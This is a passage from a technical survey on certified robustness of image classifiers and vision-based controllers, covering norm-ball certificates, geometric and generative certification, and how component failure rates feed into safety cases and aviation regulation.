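The high average correlation is probably due in part to some models being better at everything, an effect that Taori and colleagues' method would have removed. A team choosing the best of several models can still use the correlation, but it can't infer a failure rate in real snow from the score in artificial snow. Both kinds of snow lie far outside a certified ball. Agnihotri and colleagues also used only one of the five severity levels, and *CNS-Bench* (2025) found that the ranking of models can change as a shift becomes more severe.

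### When the correct label changes inside the ball

A model's output can also stay the same when it should change. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, altered handwritten digits until people read a different digit, keeping each change within a radius at which researchers had shown models to be robust. If a model labels the original digit correctly and its certificate covers the altered one, the certificate guarantees that the model mislabels the altered digit.

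To produce these images, a program took a test digit and searched the training images of other digits for the closest match, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then changed the test digit towards that match as far as the radius allowed. The program made 100 images for each setting, and one of the researchers edited another 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit.

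| ℓ∞ radius (pixel values from 0 to 1) | Made by | Alterations that changed the label people gave |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues tried the images on a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at a radius of 0.4. By the argument from certified accuracy, no attack within that radius should make the network fail on more than 13% of the test set. On the program's images, the network's output matched the original label 96% of the time, as one would expect from the certificates, but it matched the label people gave only 63% of the time. On the images made by hand, it matched the label people gave 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but the 87% figure assumes that the original label is right everywhere in the ball.

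Training for robustness made the problem worse. When digits were altered at radius 0.3 and people read them as different digits, an ordinary network matched the human label 33% of the time, while a network trained to resist changes of that size never matched it.

These results weaken the evidence for r-separation. Yang and colleagues' measurements implied an r of 0.369 for MNIST, but people had centred and straightened those digits, and the dataset contains only a small part of the images a person could read as digits. Tramèr and colleagues found readable digits with different labels only 0.3 apart, so the MNIST balls of radius 0.3 that Dong and colleagues used can contain images with different correct labels. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite an experiment in which changes of 25/255, almost exactly the radius of Dong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 cells, reliably misled human labellers.

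Changes to an image's true class matter much more for claims about attacks than for claims about random noise. Random noise will practically never turn a 3 into a 5, so a failure rate averaged over random points in the ball hardly changes, but an attacker can choose a point where the class has changed. Small radii reduce this danger but don't remove it, since Afzal and colleagues found ambiguous digits even at an MNIST radius of 0.03. An assessor who wants to claim a failure rate under attack should therefore ask people to label altered images at the claimed radius, including some that a person has deliberately tried to turn into another class.

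Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure that would solve this problem is as hard as the original classification task. If every input were closer to all inputs with its own label than to any input with another label, anyone could classify perfectly by choosing the nearest of one labelled example per class. Ordinary norms are far from this ideal. In one ImageNet photograph, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple is an ℓ2 change of 19, while random noise of the same size is barely visible. A model certified at that radius around the goldfinch photograph would have to call the pineapple a goldfinch. Certified ℓ2 radii for ImageNet are around 1, far too small to force this particular error.

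### Certificates around wrong answers

According to Cullen and colleagues, a certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different output. Researchers often describe it as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, but this is equivalent only if the output at the centre is correct. Researchers can check whether it is correct on a test set, but an operator usually can't. Because mislabelled and attacked images can also have certificates, Cullen and colleagues conclude that the only reliable information an operator can act on is the absence of a certificate.

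If an attacker can move an image by at most ε, and the operator certifies the received image at a radius of at least ε, the certified ball contains the original image. The model therefore gives the original the same label, so if that label is wrong, the attacker didn't cause the mistake.

A large radius can also be evidence that the label is right. Zargarbashi and colleagues' results for randomised smoothing on ImageNet imply that 76% of images with a certificate of any size had the correct label. The share rose to 80% for radii of at least 0.14, 87% for at least 0.5 and 90% for at least 0.75. An operator could use these figures to decide which images to send to a person for review. However, they come from unattacked test images, and an attacker who can change an image by more than the radius could produce a wrong label with a large certificate. Cullen and colleagues accept that radii may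 help to rank inputs by risk, but call this a heuristic without theoretical support.

Cullen and colleagues worry more broadly that the word "guarantee" will lead people to drop other protections. They also suggest limiting access to the certificates, because attackers can use them to learn where searching is pointless. They agree that partial protection is better than none, but think false confidence is likely to outweigh the benefit. They support this prediction about people's behaviour mainly with an analogy to differential privacy, where companies can use a mathematical guarantee as advertising, rather than with observations of deployed certified models. But the research they criticise does invite false confidence, because calculating a headline certified accuracy requires true labels, which nobody has in operation.

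### Where small perturbations are the real hazard

The case for norm balls is strongest when the errors in use come from noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start with a model whose boundary between right and wrong outputs is flat. If the boundary is a distance d from an image, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ crosses it with probability μ = Φ(−d/σ). Solving for the distance gives

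d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54, away. The nearest error is 24 times closer than the typical noisy copy, even though the model is not unusual.

Ford and colleagues attacked several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks and found errors at roughly the distances the formula predicts, even though neural networks don't have flat boundaries. So adversarial examples and errors under noise are largely the same problem, and a method that pushes the nearest error farther away should also reduce errors under noise. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training improved accuracy under both noise and blur, but it lowered accuracy under the most severe loss of contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%. An MNIST network was an exception even for noise, because adversarial training made it more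 robust to small perturbations but no more accurate on noisy digits.

Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that holds for any model, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If the model gets a share μ of an image's noisy copies wrong, at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The inequality also works in reverse, and then it turns certificates into a failure rate. If more than half of the noisy copies are correctly labelled and certified at an ℓ2 radius r, then

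error rate under noise ≤ Φ(−r/σ)

For a bound of one in a million, r has to be 4.75 times σ. Hu and colleagues' LipNeXt provides ℓ2 certificates at a radius of 36/255, enough for noise with a standard deviation of 7.5 brightness steps. The assessor needs only five noisy copies. If at most half of all such copies could be certified, five random ones would all pass at most 1 time in 32, so five passes give 97% confidence in the bound. Testing without certificates would take three million noisy copies of the same image.

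This is a rare case in which certificates support a very low failure rate with little testing, even for images beyond the certified radius. A typical noisy copy of an ImageNet photograph is at a distance of about 11 from the original, while each certificate covers a distance of only 0.14. But the bound applies to one image at a time, and LipNeXt labelled and certified only 41.2% of unaltered ImageNet test images at that radius. The bound also assumes that the noise is Gaussian and independent in every colour value, which only approximates camera noise, and that the noise leaves the correct label unchanged.

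Other small changes also cause many failures in practice. Ford and colleagues found that an ImageNet network's accuracy on very noisy images fell from 57% to 10% when the same images were saved as JPEG files, although people could hardly see the difference. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that six large vision models from companies including OpenAI and Meta were generally not robust to nine kinds of everyday edit, including JPEG compression and adjustments of brightness and contrast. Changes that look small to a person can still fall outside a norm ball. For example, changing every colour value by one step already exceeds an ℓ2 radius of 1, so an operator would have to measure real edits before relying on a certificate to cover them.

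A norm ball also suits attacks whose strength has a known physical limit, such as interference added to a sensor's signal. The limit has to come from the equipment, because Gilmer and colleagues' examples show that attackers will not choose to stay inside the ball.

Norm balls also serve as a toy problem, whether or not they contain the errors that occur in use. Gilmer and colleagues recall that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced them for this purpose, hoping that solutions would carry over to harder problems. An altered image inherits the label of the original, so researchers can grade a model on new inputs automatically. By 2018 the best defences trained on the toy problem itself and did not carry over. The proof techniques have carried over better. For example, branch and bound, which verifiers use on norm balls, also bounds the failure probability of small aircraft controllers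 over their whole input range.

### Claims that a norm-ball certificate can support

| Claim | What it needs besides the certificate |
|---|---|
| No change of up to r alters this output | Nothing |
| An attacker limited to r did not alter this output | A certificate for the received input, and a reason to believe the limit |
| The failure rate under changes of up to r is at most q | A random labelled sample from the operational profile, and a check that people's labels stay the same within r |
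| Sensor noise causes at most one error per million on this image | Certificates for several noisy copies, and a good model of the noise |
| The failure rate is low in fog, with a new camera or for new kinds of object | Labelled inputs from those conditions, which would support the claim without any certificate |

An operator can estimate how much certificates help by listing the causes of failure. Suppose certificates limit failures from sensor noise to one per million inputs, but 2% of inputs arrive in fog and the model gets 10% of those wrong. Fog then causes 2,000 failures per million inputs, so larger norm balls would barely lower the system's failure rate. A certificate could reduce the fog failures only if its region were defined by how fog changes an image. Researchers have built certificates of this kind for some changes, including rotations and certain kinds of weather.

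## Can certified regions be redrawn to match real variation?

Rotating a photograph by 10° changes most of its pixels, many of them by more than any certified norm ball allows, yet a single number describes the change. A certificate can use that number instead of pixel distance. Let T(x, θ) be the image x rotated by θ degrees, and y its correct label. The statement to prove is then

for all θ from −30 to 30: f(T(x, θ)) = y

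The rotated images form a curve in the space of all images, and a curve is far easier to cover than a ball with hundreds of dimensions. Changes of this kind cause errors. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) reports that random brightness changes of up to 40% cut an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%.

### Splitting a range of angles

Balunovic, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced a tool called DeepG. For each pixel, it finds two straight lines that enclose the pixel's value as the angle changes. It builds the lower line in three steps:

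1. Rotate the image by a few sampled angles, and fit a line just below the pixel's values at those angles.
2. Calculate how fast the gap between the pixel's value and the line can change with the angle.
3. Measure the gap in the middle of many short stretches of the range, and lower the line enough to allow for any dip in between.

Suppose the pixel's value falls at most 0.002 below the line at the midpoints, the stretches are 0.1° wide, and the gap changes by at most 0.2 per degree. DeepG then lowers the line by 0.002 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.012. A verifier checks all images whose pixels stay between their lines.

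Some of those images are not rotations of the original, because straight lines only approximate how pixels change. Over a wide range of angles the approximation is poor and the proof often fails, so the tool splits the range and proves each interval separately. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, reformulated the calculation so that a graphics card can process all pixels at once. They tested their version, Super-DeepG, on 100 images per network:

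| Change | Pieces | Correct without the change | Correct and certified | DeepG, time per image | Super-DeepG, time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° either way | 10 | 98% | 86% | 48 s | 1.1 s |
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° either way | 60 | 98% | 98% | 211 s | 0.4 s |
| MNIST, shift up to 1 pixel in each direction | 100 | 99% | 98% | 461 s | 1.3 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° either way | 20 | 74% | 65% | 2,390 s | 7.6 s |

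With intervals of 1° instead of 6°, the verifier certified every digit that the network classified correctly. This took 60 proofs per image, whereas halving the brightness range of every pixel would take 2⁷⁸⁴ proofs. The number of pieces still grows exponentially with the number of parameters, so splitting is practical only for changes described by a few parameters.

The bound from certified accuracy works for rotations too. If the 100 digits were a random sample from the operational profile, two failures would give a 95% upper bound of 6.2% on the failure rate, even if an attacker chose the angle for each image.

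Looser approximations take less time, and training can partly make up for their looseness. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) introduces a verifier fast enough to use during training. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with it, this verifier and Super-DeepG both certify about 63% of images against rotations of up to 10°. On a network trained without it, the faster verifier certifies at most 23%, while Super-DeepG certifies 65%.

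For larger networks, Li, Rimanic and colleagues use randomised smoothing, but they add the noise to the parameters of the change instead of the pixels. Brightness is the simplest case. As with Kumar and colleagues' colour shifts, two changes in a row are equivalent to a single one, as long as no pixel reaches pure white. The usual smoothing formula therefore applies, with the radius measured in brightness. With σ = 0.2, if the winning label gets 99% of the votes and the runner-up 1%, the label stays the same for any brightness change up to 0.47.

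Rotation is harder because rotating an image requires estimating pixel values between the original grid points, so two rotations in a row don't give quite the same image as one rotation by the combined angle. Li, Rimanic and colleagues sample many angles and bound how far any rotated image can be from the nearest sampled one. At each sampled angle, they then need an ordinary norm-ball certificate with a radius large enough to cover this distance, so that the balls together include every rotation in the range. On ImageNet, this method certified 30.4% of images for rotations of up to 30°.

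All these proofs assume that the formula for T describes the real change. But a tilted camera records parts of the scene that were outside the upright photograph, and the picture may also be blurred. A rotation certificate doesn't cover either difference.

### Noise, brightness and contrast on a runway

*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) applied such certificates to a prototype network from Airbus. The network sorts 32 × 32 pixel greyscale images into four classes: aircraft, vehicles, people and no object. It labelled 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly.

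To check brightness, the researchers put an extra layer in front of the network that adds one number b, between −β and β, to every pixel. For contrast, the layer multiplies each pixel's difference from a fixed grey level by a number c. A standard verifier can then treat b or c as an input. Any error within a small range also lies within every larger range, so the researchers could deduce nearly 60% of the answers without running the verifier.

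The paper found the classifier considerably more vulnerable to pixel noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. It calls this somewhat reassuring, because engineers can reduce camera noise but can't predict the weather or the time of day.

But part of this result follows from the definitions. A noise ball of radius 0.1 lets each pixel change by up to 0.1 in either direction, so it includes brightening or darkening every pixel by 0.1. The classifier therefore can't be less robust to brightness than to noise at the same setting. The same is true of contrast, since a contrast setting of 0.1 changes no pixel by more than 0.074. To learn which change is the greatest hazard, an operator would need to know how large each one is in real taxiing. Even with complete certificates for all three changes, the classifier would misclassify 14.7% of the unaltered test images.

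*Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (Duong, Le and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of an extra layer to a broad class of changes in which the parts of an input vary together. Some follow the same linear rule at every position, and others follow a rule that varies with position. The paper's tool, VeriS, turns the rule into a small network, attaches it to the model and passes the result to existing verifiers. It verified 78% of 5,508 problems from image classification, audio processing and healthcare. Because these are benchmark problems, the 78% is not an estimate of how often any model is safe in use.

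### From proved angles to a failure probability

An operator who knows how often each angle occurs can turn proved intervals into a failure probability. By the uncovered-mass bound, the probability of failure on one image is at most the probability that the angle falls outside every interval with a proof. Suppose the camera's tilt follows a normal distribution with mean zero, and the verifier has tried all 60 intervals between −30° and 30°:

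| Intervals without a proof | Bound if the tilt's standard deviation is 10° | Bound if it is 15° |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27% | 4.6% |
| 27° to 30° | 0.48% | 5.9% |
| 0° to 3° | 12.1% | 12.5% |

In the last two rows, the verifier proved 57 of the 60 intervals, but the bounds differ greatly because small tilts are much more common than large ones. The spread of the tilt matters just as much. If the operator believes the standard deviation is 10° but it is 15°, the true bound in the second row is twelve times the calculated one.

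The same calculation gives a failure rate across images. For the MNIST network with 60 intervals, at most 6.2% of images lack a full certificate, with 95% confidence. The rest can fail only at tilts beyond 30°, which have a probability of 0.27% if the standard deviation is 10°. The failure rate is therefore at most about 6.4% if the tilt doesn't depend on what the image shows. Nearly all of this bound comes from having tested only 100 images, so testing more images would lower it far more than certifying a wider range of angles.

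### Learning the changes from data

No simple formula describes how fog or a different lamp changes a photograph. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, instead train a generator on pairs of pictures, one of which is an altered version of the other. The generator g takes an image x and a short list of numbers z, called a latent code, and produces an altered image. The learned perturbation set is

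S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }

The set should contain a close match for every real change, and real changes should have a high probability under the generator. Wong and Kolter prove that a conditional variational autoencoder, a common type of generator, has both properties for a given pair of original and changed inputs if its training objective reaches certain thresholds on that pair. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the objective will reach those thresholds on new pairs, so Wong and Kolter measured the match on test images. The average error was 0.005 for 12 kinds of CIFAR-10 corruption and 0.006 for scenes photographed under 25 lighting conditions.

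These errors may be large compared with a norm ball. If 0.005 is the mean squared error per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, a typical pixel is off by √0.005, or about 0.07, which is 18 brightness steps. The CIFAR-10 certificates that Ladner and colleagues reported cover at most 8 steps. Even if a model is right on every generated image, a norm ball of that size around the generated image closest to a typical real image would not reach the real one.

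Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, prove that a classifier is right on every image in a learned set. They join the generator to the classifier, so that the combined network takes a latent code z as input, and verify it over a small ball of these codes. This is hard because image generators usually end in smooth S-shaped functions, which verifiers approximate with straight lines. When the approximation produces an apparent error, the method checks it on the real functions and, if the error is not real, tightens the approximation at that point and tries again.

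For each kind of change, Wu and colleagues tested 100 images that the classifier labelled correctly:

| Learned change | Proved at latent radius 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Brightness, CIFAR-10 | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| Fog, CIFAR-10 | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| Rotation, MNIST | 51 | 11 | 1 |

Even a radius of 0.5 covers only a minority of the changes the generator can make. Under the generator's distribution, each number in z is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The probability that z lies within 0.5 of zero is 38% if z has one number, 12% if it has two, and lower if it has more. So even for blur, where 94 of the 100 images have a proof at this radius, the proofs leave at least 62% of the generator's variation uncovered.

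Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as good as the generator. If the verifier finds an error, it produces a picture that a person can inspect to see whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. A successful proof produces no picture to inspect, so a generator that makes unrealistically thin fog could go unnoticed.

Wong and Kolter also apply randomised smoothing to the latent codes, as an alternative to verification through the generator. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that smoothing gives a probabilistic guarantee, while verification gives a deterministic one. Both methods rely on the generator to represent the real changes.

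Verification can also bound a probability over latent codes directly. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, consider all the pictures that a generator makes from points on the line between two latent codes. A network built from ReLU units bends this line into a chain of straight segments. The method gives each segment a weight equal to its share of the original line, and saves memory by replacing groups of short segments with boxes. It then adds up the weights of the segments and boxes on which the classifier's output is certainly right.

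In one example, the line gradually added a moustache to a photograph of a face. A network kept its original answer about whether the person had a beard with a probability between 0.83522 and 0.83528. These bounds are guaranteed, but only if every point on the line is equally likely, which is assumed for convenience rather than measured from real faces. The published version, *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021), calls the verifier GenProve.

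### Steering and braking from generated pictures

A controller that steers by camera raises a further problem, because each action affects what the camera sees next. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied an aircraft taxiing down a runway in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. Two numbers describe the aircraft's state, its distance from the centre line and its heading error. The researchers trained a generator to produce the camera image from these two numbers and two latent variables. The generator and controller together form a network with four inputs instead of one per pixel.

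They divided the possible states into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier found the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated picture could cause, and the equations of motion gave the cells the aircraft could reach next. Repeating this step showed that an aircraft starting on the runway with a reasonably small heading error stays on it. If the aircraft starts within the runway's limits with a heading error of up to 10°, it gets close to the centre line within 16 seconds.

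The proof covers every picture that the generator can make from the permitted latent codes. Applying it to a real aircraft requires assuming that the camera produces no others. All 10,000 training pictures came from a flight simulator and showed one 200-metre stretch of one runway. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) describes two simplifications that made the proof feasible. Katz and colleagues shrank colour pictures of 200 × 360 pixels to greyscale ones of 8 × 16, and replaced the original generator with a smaller network that imitates it. They also cut the range of each latent number from ±1 to ±0.8, because the generator made unrealistic pictures near the edges. This removed 36% of the latent square from the proof.

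*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) verifies a simulated car that has to brake before it hits an obstacle. The paper divides the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. If a verifier proves a cell safe, the car stops in time from every start in that cell, whatever latent codes the generator uses at each step. The operator therefore needs to know only how often each starting cell occurs. The last column of the table assumes all starts are equally likely and counts every cell without a proof as a failure.

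| Generator and verifier | Cells proved safe | Cells with a known failure | Unresolved | Upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, *Scalable Surrogate Verification* | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 73.3% |
| Greyscale, Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 34.6% |
| Colour, Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 53.2% |

In the greyscale case, better verification alone halves the bound. The true failure probability could be far lower than 34.6%, because a cell with one known failure may contain mostly safe starts. It could also be higher in real traffic, if drivers tend to meet obstacles at the distances and speeds of the failing cells.

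For the colour pictures, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the system's original image-reading network with one that is easier to verify. In 10 hours of graphics-card time, they could verify 120 cells with the replacement but only 10 cells with a network of the original design and size. However, the easier proofs apply to a less accurate system, which misjudges distances by an average of 0.38 metres, compared with 0.17 for the larger network.

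### What the generator leaves out

Suppose a share m of inputs in use show changes that the formula or generator cannot reproduce, and a share u of the remaining inputs have no proof. Then

failure rate ≤ m + (1 − m)u

If u is 0.5% and glare that the generator never learned affects 2% of frames, the bound is about 2.5%. More proofs can reduce u, but they can't bring the bound below 2%.

Katz and colleagues look for missing variation by searching for the generated picture closest to each training picture. An operator would have to repeat this search with new camera frames, because the training pictures show only conditions that the generator was trained on. Even a close match differs from the real picture, so the proof would also have to cover a norm ball around every generated picture. Katz and colleagues leave this combined proof to future work.

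If someone produced such a proof, and 3,000 independent frames all fell inside the balls, the 3/n rule would bound the share of uncovered frames at 0.1%. The taxiing controller makes about 16 steering decisions in 16 seconds, so up to 1.6% of runs of that length could still include an uncovered frame. Akinwande and colleagues report that their generator reproduces unseen frames more faithfully than earlier ones did, but those unseen frames also come from a simulator, and no formal guarantee connects the generator to a real camera.

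The distribution of the covered changes also needs measuring. This is easiest when each parameter is a physical quantity, because an instrument can record a camera's tilt or the light level without anyone labelling images. Akinwande and colleagues tie ranges of their latent codes to ranges of physical conditions such as lighting. The latent numbers in Katz and colleagues' generator have no such physical meaning, so no instrument can measure how often each value occurs.

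## What does a component's failure rate say about the whole system?

The operational failure rate λ measures wrong outputs per input, but the people responsible for a vehicle need to know how often it will hit something. Many wrong outputs are harmless, and other parts of the system may correct a harmful one in time. Errors also tend to come in runs, because one camera frame looks much like the next.

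### Harmless and harmful errors

Dong and colleagues give the example of a classifier for traffic lights, where labelling a red light green is dangerous and the opposite error only affects performance. Suppose one network makes 100 errors per million inputs, one of which is red labelled green, and a second makes 50 errors, five of which are. The second network has half the failure rate but is five times as dangerous. If an assessor can put a cost on each kind of error, the relevant quantity is

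expected harm per input = Σ P(correct label i, output j) × cost(i, j)

*Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks for early signs of failure in a satellite's reaction wheels, the spinning discs that turn the satellite. The system distinguishes four types of anomaly, each with three levels of urgency. A missed anomaly can end the mission, while a false alarm wastes the ground crew's time, but a single accuracy figure would give all the system's errors the same weight. On validation data, the system gave false alarms for 1.9% of normal recordings. It labelled as normal 6.7% of the least urgent anomalies of one type, but none of the more urgent anomalies of any type. For another type, it rated 14.4% of the most urgent anomalies one level too low.

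Robustness evidence can account for the severity of errors. A verifier can be set to check for only dangerous label changes, and Dong and colleagues recommend counting only safety-related errors when estimating cell failure rates.

### Thirty frames a second

Suppose a vehicle's camera takes 30 frames a second and the classifier mislabels one frame in 10,000. In an hour the classifier processes 108,000 frames and mislabels 10.8 on average, however the errors are spaced. Suppose also that the vehicle acts on a label only after it has appeared in three consecutive frames, and that consecutive mislabeled frames always get the same wrong label.

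| How the errors occur | Separate runs of errors per hour | Runs of three frames or more |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in each frame | 10.8 | One in 9.3 million hours |
| Always in runs of 30 frames | 0.36 | One in 2.8 hours |
| 99% of wrong frames independently, 1% in runs of 30 | 10.7 | One in 280 hours |

If errors are independent, the chance that three given frames are all wrong is (10⁻⁴)³ = 10⁻¹². If each error instead lasts a second, the vehicle acts on a wrong label over three million times as often, although the per-frame error rate λ is still 10⁻⁴. Even if only 1% of the wrong frames come in long runs, those runs cause practically all the wrong actions.

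Correlated errors are sometimes preferable. If one wrong frame were enough to cause harm, a vehicle whose errors came in runs of 30 would have 0.36 incidents an hour, compared with 10.8 if the errors were spread out.

A tester can't distinguish the three cases with a test set of shuffled photographs. The tester needs labelled footage in its original order, and has to count runs of errors instead of individual errors. To support a claim of at most one long run per 1,000 hours, the 3/n rule requires about 3,000 hours of footage without a long run.

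Norm-ball certificates probably help least with long runs of errors. Sensor noise changes from frame to frame, so the errors it causes are close to independent, and the three-frame rule already removes nearly all of them. Longer runs are more likely to come from low sun, dirt on the lens or an object of an unfamiliar shape, which certified balls rarely cover. Certificates can help with long runs caused by a constant sensor error or a sustained attack, if either stays within the certified radius.

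Dong and colleagues avoid the correlation between frames by counting only one frame per object, the first in which the object is large enough to classify. They treat these inputs as independent, so λ becomes a failure rate per object. If a vehicle meets 20 objects on a mission and λ is one in 1,000, it misclassifies at least one object in that first frame on about 2% of missions. Objects on the same mission share the same water and light, so their errors may not be fully independent either. The tracking function handles the later frames, and Dong and colleagues leave the assessment of its reliability to future work.

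### From a wrong label to a collision

Their main case study is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment in a tank. Its detector, a version of the widely used YOLOv3 network, must recognise six kinds of object, including pipes, oil barrels and the vehicle's docking cage.

The analysis starts with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which specialists go through the design with guide words such as "too late", "no value" and "wrong value". For each deviation, they ask what could cause it and what could follow. One published entry concerns the data that the detector sends to obstacle avoidance and path planning:

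| Step | Entry for "wrong value" |
|---|---|
| Cause | Misclassification |
| Consequences | Erratic navigation, unsafe distance to equipment, collision, failed inspection |
| Mitigations | Acoustic guidance, a minimum reliability for classifying critical objects, keeping the maximum safe distance when uncertain |

Since a deviation can have several causes and consequences, the researchers next write out event chains that each link one cause to one consequence. The chain in the case study starts with the misclassification of a piece of equipment, passes through three intermediate events, and ends with the vehicle unsafely close to the equipment.

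A fault tree joins such chains with logic gates. At an OR gate, any one of several events is enough to cause the next, so for small probabilities the result is roughly their sum. At an AND gate, two events must both happen:

P(both) = P(first) × P(second, given the first)

Dong and colleagues describe how to pass probabilities up the tree, and how to work down from a tolerable risk at the top to a target for each component. They don't put numbers into the tree, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the operator accepts a loss of safe distance on one mission in 10,000, and allots half of that to faults such as a jammed propeller. The other half, 0.00005, is for missions on which the classifier is wrong and acoustic guidance fails to correct the error.

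If acoustic guidance misses one in 100 of the classifier's errors, the classifier is allowed to be wrong on one mission in 200. With 20 objects per mission, that is one object in 4,000, and 12,000 labelled objects without an error would support the claim at 95% confidence. But suppose objects that are hard to make out on camera, such as a barrel half buried in silt, also tend to be hard to make out on sonar, and acoustic guidance misses one error in five. The classifier's target then falls to one object in 80,000, and supporting that claim takes 240,000 objects without an error. The classifier's target therefore depends on how often another component fails on the inputs that the classifier gets wrong, which can't be measured by testing the two components separately.

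### The target and the estimate

The required bound on λ, P_req, has no numerical value in the case study. For the system as a whole, Dong and colleagues suggest using the performance of human divers or people steering vehicles remotely as a benchmark. They acknowledge that these statistics may not exist, and urge manufacturers and operators to collect them. Several established principles also compare a new system with an existing one. French law requires new railway technology to be at least as safe as comparable existing systems, and makers of new medical devices in the United States must show substantial equivalence to a device already on the market. Applying either principle to the vehicle would require the same statistics.

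The researchers estimate λ with the same sampling method as for MNIST and CIFAR-10, using balls of radius 0.06. They publish the estimated failure rate and its 97.5% upper bound only as graphs against the number of balls. The estimated profile is fairly flat, so the result is much like a plain average over the balls. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a radius of 0.06 allows each colour value to change by up to 15 brightness steps. The estimate therefore has the same weakness as the one for CIFAR-10, because it describes pictures with more random noise than a good camera would produce.

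Dong and colleagues report that adversarial training made the vehicle's detector more robust, but its mean average precision on test images, a detection score with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.917 to 0.854. For the docking cage, the score fell from 0.911 to 0.715. An operator mostly worried about the vehicle hitting its docking cage could easily prefer the less robust detector. The case study gives no value for P_req, so it can't establish whether either detector is reliable enough.

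### Where robustness evidence enters the safety argument

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. Dong and colleagues lay theirs out as claims, each supported by narrower claims or by evidence. The claim that the system is acceptably safe rests on the claim that it meets all its safety requirements, which the fault tree divides into requirements for components. The claim for the detector is then split into claims about classification, localisation, timing and tracking. The classification claim is that λ is at most P_req with a stated confidence, and the cell-based reliability model supports it. Robustness results are used only in that model, as the failure rates of individual cells.

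| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| The requirements cover all the hazards | Judgement of the specialists in the hazard study |
| The target for the whole system is tolerable | Judgement, with human performance as a proposed benchmark |
| The fault tree includes the important paths to failure | Judgement |
| Localisation, timing and tracking are reliable enough | Not yet developed |
| The recorded inputs follow the operational profile | Partly data, partly knowledge of how people will use the vehicle |
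| All inputs in a cell have the same correct label | Distances measured in a dataset, plus an assumption about unseen inputs |
| A cell's failure rate has the estimated value | Robustness tests, plus an assumption about how inputs are distributed in the cell |
| λ is at most P_req | Calculation, if all the assumptions of the reliability model hold |

Dong and colleagues write the assumptions into the safety case as side-claims, which an assessor has to justify for each application. They say some claims are hard to argue in general and need expert judgement case by case. This openness is a strength because a reviewer can see what to challenge. But doubts about different claims can add up. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure of the bound on λ if the assumptions hold, 90% sure that they do hold, and 90% sure that the fault tree is complete. In the worst case, the assessor can be only 75% sure of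 the whole argument. A perfect proof that the bound follows from the assumptions would raise that to 80%.

The number of tests needed to support a claimed failure rate depends on that rate, and the 3/n rule applies whether there are a thousand possible inputs or 10²³⁶. Dong and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they argue for robustness evidence partly on the grounds that ordinary testing would need a very large sample because there are so many possible images. In an earlier version of the paper, they also object that test sets rarely follow the operational profile. This is true, but the same problem affects the data from which the cell method estimates the profile.

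### What standards and regulators ask for

Aviation has long kept proofs about software separate from failure probabilities. Under DO-178C, the standard for conventional airborne software, developers must meet more objectives when a failure would have worse consequences, but meeting them doesn't establish a numerical failure rate for the software. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) considers such standards insufficient for AI, because AI developers start from data rather than detailed requirements.

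The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is drafting rules to fill that gap. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07), which it expects to maintain the current level of safety and meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not published its responses by 10 September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

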